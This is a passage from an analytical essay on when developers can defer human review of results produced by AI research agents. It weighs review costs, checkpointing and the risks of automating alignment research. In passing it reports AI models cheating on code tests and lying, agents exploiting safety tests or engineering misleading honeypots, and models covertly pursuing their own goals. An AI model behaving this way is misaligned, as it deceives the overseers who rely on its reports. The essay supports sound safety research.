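The break-even rate depends on how widely the delays vary as well as on their average. Suppose half of all errors surface after one cycle and half after nine. The average delay is still five cycles, but the average loss is 532 hours, compared with 82 if every error surfaced after five cycles, and the break-even rate falls to about 2 percent. A few errors that stay hidden for a long time account for nearly all of the loss, which is another reason to set a firm deadline in the acceptance record.

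If a milestone's reach grows more slowly, by 12 dependents per cycle instead of doubling, *L* is 140 hours after ten cycles and the break-even rate is 7 percent.

In some kinds of work the loss may hardly grow at all. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix an error the longer it stayed in a system, although many software engineers believe there is one. This is a reason for caution about the table, though a software repair differs from a research rollback. A programmer can often fix a fault in one place, and the code that relies on it then works, but a team that filtered its training data with a faulty probe has to filter the data and train the model again.

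Agents could do most of that work. If they redo the dependents and a person spends six minutes on each, *L* falls from 82 to about 26 hours, and the break-even rate rises from 12 to 38 percent. A developer with good records and automatic reruns can therefore defer review far more often, as long as a person can tell in six minutes whether a rerun worked.

### The cost of judging later evidence

Three hours may be too low an estimate for *j*. When the agents report that the filter project's model is more honest, someone has to decide whether that is true by checking whether the agents trained the comparison model properly, whether the honesty questions were good, and how many runs the agents tried before reporting this one. The project's success is itself a milestone reported by agents, so judging it raises the same questions that the developer put off asking about the probe.

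If the staff accept the project's report without looking into it, they are using one unverified result to confirm another. If they review the project as thoroughly as they would have reviewed the probe, *j* equals *r* and the right side of the inequality is zero. Reviewing the probe at once would then have been better at any error rate above zero, because waiting only postponed the detailed review while any error kept spreading.

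A reviewer can judge the later evidence much faster when the developer specified a clear test in advance. For the model that lies about one subject, the other team already knows which answers are lies. The reviewer only has to confirm that the test ran as planned and count how many lies the probe caught, instead of reading several thousand lines of code.

One later outcome can also test many earlier results. Suppose the company's next model depends on eight unverified milestones, and people need 16 hours to judge whether the model is as honest as the developer predicted. That is longer than reviewing any one milestone would take, but it averages only 2 hours per milestone. Waiting saves less time if the model falls short, because someone then has to find out which of the eight was wrong. A success confirms only the milestones that the model could not have succeeded without.

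Deferral saves the most when nobody ever uses most of the milestones. An unused result needs no judgment and spreads no error. If *u* is the share of milestones that later work uses, reviewing at once is cheaper when

*u* × *p* × *q* × *L* > *r* − *u* × *j*

If later work uses one milestone in four, the break-even rate in the example rises from 12 to 64 percent. The developer could also review each milestone only when a team first asks for it. This takes an average of 2.5 hours per milestone instead of 10, but the first team has to wait for the review.

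### How often to save a restore point

The loss from a late error also depends on how much work the developer has to throw away. When restore points are closer together, a rollback discards less sound work, but the program spends more time saving them. Supercomputer operators face this tradeoff because *silent errors*, such as a flipped bit in memory, corrupt a calculation without stopping it.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, show that the best interval between restore points is about

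√(2 × *C* × *μ*)

where *C* is the time it takes to save a restore point and *μ* is the mean time between errors. With an interval of *T* hours, saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. An error strikes halfway through an interval on average, so redoing the lost work takes up about *T*/(2*μ*). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal.

If saving takes 2 hours and an error occurs every 400 hours, the best interval between saves is √1,600, or 40 hours. Saving and redoing work then each take 5 percent of the time. An interval of 20 or 80 hours would raise the total from 10 to 12.5 percent.

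The best interval between restore points does not depend on the detection delay. If an error goes unnoticed for 80 hours, those 80 hours are lost whether the restore points are 20 or 60 hours apart, so the delay increases the loss from every error without favoring any interval. An earlier paper had added the mean delay to the mean time between errors in the formula, but Aupy and colleagues proved that this was wrong.

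This result requires someone to trace the error to its source, because otherwise nobody knows which restore point is the last good one. That restore point must also still exist. Suppose the program keeps only the latest *k* restore points. If delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare, the chance that an error surfaces too late is at most

e^(−(*k* − 1) × *T*/*d*)

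where *d* is the mean delay. With five restore points, an interval of 40 hours and a mean delay of 80 hours, this is e⁻², or about 14 percent. Keeping eleven restore points would bring it below 1 percent.

Faster saving can make this problem worse. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a supercomputer keeps three restore points and takes ten minutes to save each. The best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance of an unrecoverable error during ten days of work is about 1 in 2,600. If saving takes only one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes. The three restore points then cover a much shorter period, and the chance of an unrecoverable error rises to 1 in 2. Lengthening the interval to about 110 minutes reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raises the wasted time from under 10 percent to 15 percent.

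Aupy and colleagues consider a second version, which they call more realistic, in which only explicit checks reveal errors. The computer runs a check just before it saves certain restore points, so those are known to be good. If a later check fails, the computer goes back through the restore points, checking each one until it finds a good one. This removes the risk of losing every good restore point.

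When checks are quick compared with saves, it helps to run several checks for each restore point. Saving several restore points for each check helps only when saving is much faster than checking. For example, when a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, the best pattern was one check for every three restore points.

The analogy does not fully hold for research. A flipped bit is an accident, so rerunning the calculation from a good state normally corrects it. If the probe is wrong because it learned from role-played lies, the agents will repeat the mistake from any restore point unless someone changes the data. The version with explicit checks also assumes a check never misses an error. If a review catches 70 percent of errors, a restore point can pass it and still be faulty.

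A supercomputer also returns its whole calculation to an earlier state, whereas a research program should keep the branches that never used the probe. The warning about discarding restore points too soon still applies. The developer should keep the restore point from before the probe was accepted until the probe is confirmed, even if it has saved many newer ones.

### What reversions reveal about errors

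*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company where output grew faster than human review. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the product). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

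The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to about 84 percent.

Reversions, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. Their share might have risen if many more faulty changes had slipped through. In the week after a change, bug fixes by the same developer were 5.3 percentage points more common if the change was AI-written, He and colleagues found. But new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers seem to have been busier in general rather than busier repairing mistakes.

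He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it does not show that the error rate stayed the same. They measured the share of changes that were reversions, which can be lower than the share of changes later reverted when the number of changes is growing rapidly. Suppose developers make 1,000 changes in January and undo 20 of them in April, when they make 2,000 changes. Reversions are then 1 percent of April's changes, although developers reverted 2 percent of January's.

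A reversion also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and choose to undo that change instead of patching it. A 2 percent reversion rate could mean that 4 percent of changes are faulty and developers revert half of them, or that 8 percent are faulty and developers revert a quarter. With less human review, people may also notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

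The share of milestones that a research program withdraws has the same weakness. If the developer withdraws 2 percent of its milestones, probably at least about 2 percent were wrong, but the true figure could be far higher. Using the withdrawal rate as *p* would favor deferral most strongly in the programs that are worst at finding their errors.

### Choosing what to review

Under the inequality, immediate review is better when many projects are about to use a result, especially if any errors would stay hidden for a long time or later evidence would be hard to judge.

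| Milestone | What matters most | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A script that loads training data faster | A fault would probably stop the next run, and few results would need redoing | Defer |
| A finding that no project needs yet | It causes no loss until someone uses it | Review on first use |
| A set of honesty questions that hundreds of agents will use to compare methods | A flaw would affect every comparison, and later scores would not expose it | Review at once |

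The probe is a harder case because its full review would take two researchers two weeks, or about 160 hours. At the developer's initial 80 percent confidence, *p* is 0.2. With *q* at 0.7 and *j* at zero, the review is worthwhile only if a late error would waste more than 160/0.14, or about 1,140 hours. An error might not waste that much time in the training-data filter or the comparison of training methods, but it could if the company had to retrain its next model. The developer could let the first two projects start without waiting for the review, then finish it before the fourth team begins training.

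A short check of the probe could be worthwhile at a much smaller late loss. Suppose four hours spent finding out where the deceptive test answers came from would catch a quarter of the possible errors, including the reliance on role-played lies. The developer would still judge the later evidence, so *j* is the same either way. The check is worthwhile if 0.2 × 0.25 × *L* is more than 4, so the late loss *L* must be above 80 hours.

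These figures apply only when the developer can repair the damage by spending hours on it. A milestone that could cause irreversible harm needs a review before use, regardless of the inequality.

To estimate the error rate *p*, the developer can fully review a random sample of the milestones it would otherwise defer. Suppose it reviews 50 and finds errors in 7, or 14 percent. Because a review catches only a fraction *q* of errors, this figure estimates *p* × *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the true error rate is about 20 percent.

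If the sampled reviews are like the ones the developer would do at once, it can decide without knowing *q*, because the inequality uses only the product. Here 0.14 × 82 is 11.5 hours, more than the 7 extra hours that a review takes, so reviewing at once seems to take fewer hours overall. But with only 50 reviews, the long-run share with errors that a review would find could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent, a range that includes the break-even share of 7/82, or 8.5 percent.

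Choosing suspicious milestones to review would find more errors per hour but overstate how common errors are. For their audits of human understanding, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some items for risk and others at random, either overall or within each part of the organization. A research program could likewise sample each kind of milestone separately, because a single average could hide the difference between a low error rate for data processing and a high one for new probes.

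Rare errors take larger samples to detect. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 percent of audits would end in failure, 45 random audits give a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If 5 percent of milestones are wrong and a review catches 70 percent of the errors, the number of audits needed rises to 65.

Errors may exist even when a small sample shows none. Baudin recommends Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. After *n* reviews without an error, the estimated chance of finding one in the next review is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 4.5 percent after 20 clean reviews. Fareed uses a related method that starts from a different estimate for each type of workflow step and updates it after every outcome.

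The developer must keep sampling milestones even when deferral clearly costs less. SPC for Excel makes the same point about factories, which must inspect enough parts to know whether a supplier's process is still stable. When the developer switches its agents to a new model, it should start a new count and review a larger share of milestones until it knows the new error rate.

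## Alignment results whose failure may show too late

Comparing the hours needed for review and repair makes sense only if somebody can still make the repair. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on that. They accept that later work exposes mistakes in most fields. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That mistake lasted for decades without endangering anyone. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may release it, and the damage could be the first sign of the error.

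### The missing feedback

The argument concerns a plan for handing alignment research over to AI in stages. Agents of the current generation, Agent N, work with people to estimate the probability that the next generation, Agent N+1, is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. This estimate is called an *overall safety assessment*. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that existing agents can do the research needed to align their successors.

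Bowkis and colleagues' case against relying on later correction has five steps:

1. Researchers can't safely observe an advanced system where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as the probe.
2. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real system, and how far they depend on the same assumptions. Nobody has clear criteria for judging this well, and people tend to get such questions wrong in consistent ways.
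3. Some errors will therefore get into the safety assessment without anyone noticing.
4. In most fields, people would eventually expose such an error by using the result. Using a safety assessment means deploying the system.
5. An unsafe system could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects the error, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

The difficulty grows with the number of generations. Suppose each assessment has a 95 percent chance of being right, provided the earlier ones were. The chance that five in a row are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, and for ten it is about 60 percent. At each generation, the developer also has to judge whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

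*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what it does in people, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. Research that makes AI more capable has useful steps in between. A developer can let a trading system manage imaginary money, then real money, and later a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but an irresponsible company could take even the last step and learn from it. Griffin worries that alignment research may have no such middle steps, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the system.

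A result can also do its job well while causing harm that nobody is measuring. Wentworth's example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test of the fuel would have shown the lead's harm to people, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear. An acceptance record that named smooth running as the deciding event would have confirmed leaded gasoline almost at once.

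The argument also poses a problem for reviewing everything first, because if people's judgement is the weak point, a careful review of a safety assessment can miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, but they would need a way to know that it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but existing methods don't include a way to combine the smaller judgements when their uncertainties are linked.

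### Automation collapse

*Automation collapse*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a different difficulty, which affects how much work a developer can defer. It compares three ways of sharing safety research between people and AI. People can design a safety method and have AI fill in the details. They can let AI design the method and judge it only by testing the models it produces. Or they can let AI design the method and read the design and the reasoning behind it.

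Judging by tests is the option closest to deferred verification and looks like the least work, but it still requires careful human review. Suppose agents invent a training method meant to make models honest, and the developer looks only at how the trained models score. The developer is then trusting the whole arrangement of the agents, what they are free to do, and the tests. To justify that trust, people need a *safety case*, a written argument that the tests would catch an unsafe model if the agents produced one. They have to examine this argument as closely as they would for a method designed by people.

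The collapse in the post's title happens when a method that AI designs and people check by testing becomes, in effect, one part of a safety scheme that people designed, and meets the same objections. A developer might reply that the agents aren't trying hard enough to exploit the tests for this to matter. According to the post, people would then have to explain why that amount of effort is too little to make the tests misleading. They can avoid the collapse by reading the AI's designs and arguments, but deferral was supposed to postpone that kind of review.

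Deferral can still save time despite this argument, because one safety case can cover many methods. Suppose the case for a set of tests takes 500 hours, and reviewing a single method takes 10. The developer then spends 500 hours instead of 2,000 if there are 200 methods, but saves nothing if there are only 50. The savings also shrink if people have to redo the case whenever the models become more capable or the agents find a new way to exploit the tests. *Automation collapse* says that such a scheme might allow much faster progress, and asks only that people hold the scheme to the usual standard.

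That standard is hard to meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a model which performs well enough in a certain kind of training must be approximately aligned. It suggests combining this argument with independent evidence from tests and from the model's internals, so that the case could survive a flaw in any one part. According to the paper, nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. So developers don't yet know how to finish some of the work that they can't defer.

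Reviewers can also misread the agents' work, sometimes in ways that make a good model look bad. *Automation collapse* gives the example of a *honeypot*, a situation built to tempt a model into misbehaving. An agent could try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one triggered bad behavior in a mostly sound model. The result would look like evidence of a serious fault, and a reviewer could dismiss it only by understanding how the agent had produced it.

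### Alignment research that resembles other sciences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about feedback. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment | Question about the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks | Does it catch more of the test lies? |
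| "Normal science" | They run experiments, compare explanations, test predictions and check the mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways | Does it detect lying or only hesitant wording? |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Working out which dangers a safety case must cover | If the probe finds few lies, is that a good enough reason to release the model? |

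Carlsmith places much of alignment research under normal science and expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. Evaluating alignment research is easier in some ways, because researchers can rerun a model as often as they like, look inside it, and finish in hours an experiment that might take a biologist months. Even a deep theoretical idea can count as normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity does, because others could test its predictions.

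Conceptual research has a much weaker record. Philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about questions that are centuries old, and no one can check a conceptual forecast against the answer before having to act on it. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and that a mistake there could be worse than one in capabilities research. A team can repeat a failed training run, but a developer whose safety case is wrong may not get another try.

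Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the final judgement about a system's safety is the hard part. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to help with it, because agents could run huge numbers of tests on the methods people use to check AI research. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find more of them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, using problems that experts can judge and other people can't, but they are less confident that the answers will arrive in time.

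Experience with recent models partly supports the hopeful side. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that among the first models to undergo heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests for its code and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. People discovered these faults without a catastrophe, and Leike now thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". The fourth step of the argument is too strong for faults of this kind, because ordinary use exposed them.

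### How far tests on weaker systems carry over

A developer can test an alignment result without deploying a dangerous system by trying it on a weaker model, on a model with no access to the outside world, or on a failure that researchers already know how to measure. It is unclear how well success in these tests predicts success on a more capable system.

The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents trained models to overcome ten alignment failures. The team chose failures with established tests partly for safety, so that the outcome would not depend on open-ended human judgement. The gains carried over to larger models. In further week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but these agents were directly trying to improve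 the audit scores that measured their success.

The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 aligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is the nearest thing so far to one link in Bowkis and colleagues' chain. The two models were very close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the early Opus 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The trial is therefore evidence that a model can help to align one slightly more capable than itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a long series of such steps, or about one large step.

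Chen and colleagues also point to failures that this approach would miss. Agents can't work on a problem that nobody has a test for, and a fault that seemed too minor to measure in one generation may become dangerous in the next. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would also take days. Alignment research could then fall behind research on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

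Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks that the problems solved so far have been the easy ones. When current models misbehave, they often write out their bad reasoning in plain language, and researchers can bring the behavior out with invented scenarios. Hubinger (2025) explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a person can read the record of what such a model did and see whether it did anything wrong. Researchers will lose this way of checking when systems do things too complicated for people to follow. If Hubinger is right, a long record of fixing today's failures is only weak evidence that researchers can fix later ones. A system with aims of its own could also produce results that hold up in every ordinary use.

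Hubinger recommends more work with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault, such as lying about one subject, to test whether a method finds or fixes it. Hubinger also expects that researchers may still be able to look inside models when their behavior has become too hard to judge. A reliable deception probe would then be more valuable than it is now. A faulty probe would also be more dangerous, because people would have fewer other ways to notice its mistakes.

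A developer learns more from failures in these tests than from successes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *stress tests*, in which a team searches for any situation that breaks an assumption behind a safety plan. The team may receive unrealistic advantages to make the test stricter. Finding such a situation reveals a weakness in the plan, but the plan may still have one if the team finds nothing. The paper warns that these tests are better at revealing vulnerabilities than at guaranteeing alignment. If the probe misses a weak model's lies, the developer therefore has a good reason not to use it on a stronger model, while catching them only justifies going on to the next test.

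Carlsmith objects to the idea that researchers can learn nothing about a situation they can't safely test. People can hand a friend a knife already confident that the friend won't stab them. This is a fair reply to the most sweeping version of the argument, but people in that position have known the friend for years, whereas each new model is a somewhat different system with new abilities. Carlsmith agrees that new abilities can bring new problems, but argues that researchers could still study a more advanced system directly if they could contain it.

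The developer can measure how well its tests have carried over from one model generation to the next. It could build a probe on a model from four generations ago, using the same recipe, and run it on each later model. If the probe caught 92 percent of known lies on the original model, then 90, 87 and 85 percent on the next three, the developer would have some reason to expect a small drop on the next one. A fall to 60 percent at any step would be a warning that the recipe can fail without notice. Chen and colleagues suggest doing something similar on a larger scale, by training a forecasting model on past generations to predict which failures the next will have.

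Such records help only if the next step resembles the earlier ones. Griffin treats whether it will as one of the main open questions. A reader of the post answers that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports a hopeful trend, that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

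### The cost of waiting for review

Reviewing every alignment result before it is used may be safer than deferring review, depending on what happens in the meantime. Carlsmith worries most about a scenario in which AI agents rapidly make AI more capable while safety research still waits for a small number of slow human experts, and calls this "a recipe for disaster". A rule that required careful review only for alignment research would make that scenario more likely.

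Some forecasters expect most alignment work to take place within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The two-week review of the probe would take 4 to 8 percent of that time, and the same two researchers couldn't review much else. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast. It argues that institutional capacity, more than the agents' intelligence, limits how much useful alignment research they can do. If so, producing results faster would help little unless the institution could also use them.

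Waiting is much less dangerous if the developer also holds back the next model until the reviews are done. The developer then loses money and perhaps a competitive lead, but a more capable system doesn't arrive before the safety work is finished. Carlsmith considers such extra time extremely valuable and doubts that developers will take much of it. People may therefore disagree about deferral because they disagree about whether companies will slow down.

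Carlsmith also describes an arrangement between the two extremes, in which automated research continues while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. This is close to provisional acceptance with a parallel review, and Carlsmith notes that it works only if people find the problem before it is too late.

The risk of using an unverified safety measure also depends on whether the developer replaces existing safeguards with it or adds it to them. Suppose the chatbot's existing monitor catches half of its lies. If the developer replaces that monitor with the probe and the probe is faulty, users are worse off. If the developer keeps the monitor and also has a person review the answers the probe flags, a faulty probe mostly wastes the reviewer's time, while a good one starts catching lies right away.

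### Two questions to ask about each milestone

The objection applies to some milestones much more than others. To sort them, it helps to ask whether a harmless use would expose an error and whether the developer can undo the consequences.

| Milestone | Would a harmless use expose an error? | Can the developer undo the consequences? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster training method | Yes. The next run would be slower than promised or produce a worse model. | Yes, by training again | Defer |
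| The deception probe | Sometimes. A test on known lies would, but ordinary monitoring would not. | Yes for the data filter and the comparison of training methods, but not for the chatbot monitor | Defer for the filter and the comparison, and review before the monitor relies on it |
| A new metric for honesty | Rarely. Scores can rise whether or not models become more honest. | Yes, until someone uses the scores to justify a release | Review at once |
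| A judgement that a new model is safe to deploy | Not reliably. The use that would expose a serious error is the deployment. | Perhaps not | Review before deployment |

The decision about the training method covers only the claim that it is faster. The method might also make models less honest, and timing the training run would not show that. The developer should record the method's effect on honesty as a separate claim with its own test.

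A flaw in the metric would spread to every project that tries to raise the score, even though the metric looks harmless because it only produces numbers. People can review a metric early with modest effort, for example by applying it to a few models whose honesty they have already established in another way.

The developer can reduce the risk of a wrong safety judgement by releasing the model to a small group first. This would reveal faults that occur in everyday use while few people depend on the model. It would not help with failures that appear only when the model has more freedom or more users, or with irreversible harm.

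The earlier milestones that the safety judgement relies on also have to be verified before it is made. Suppose 30 of them are still unverified, including the probe, the metric and the finding that method B produces fewer lies. At 10 hours each, reviewing them before the release takes 300 hours, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip the review. Deferral has only postponed the work on these milestones. It saves the full review time only for milestones that no decision of this kind depends on.

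A developer can shorten that list by basing the judgement on fewer results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. People could review those studies in full. The developer could check whether the studies omit anything important by giving them to another agent and measuring how well it predicts the conclusions of the original research.
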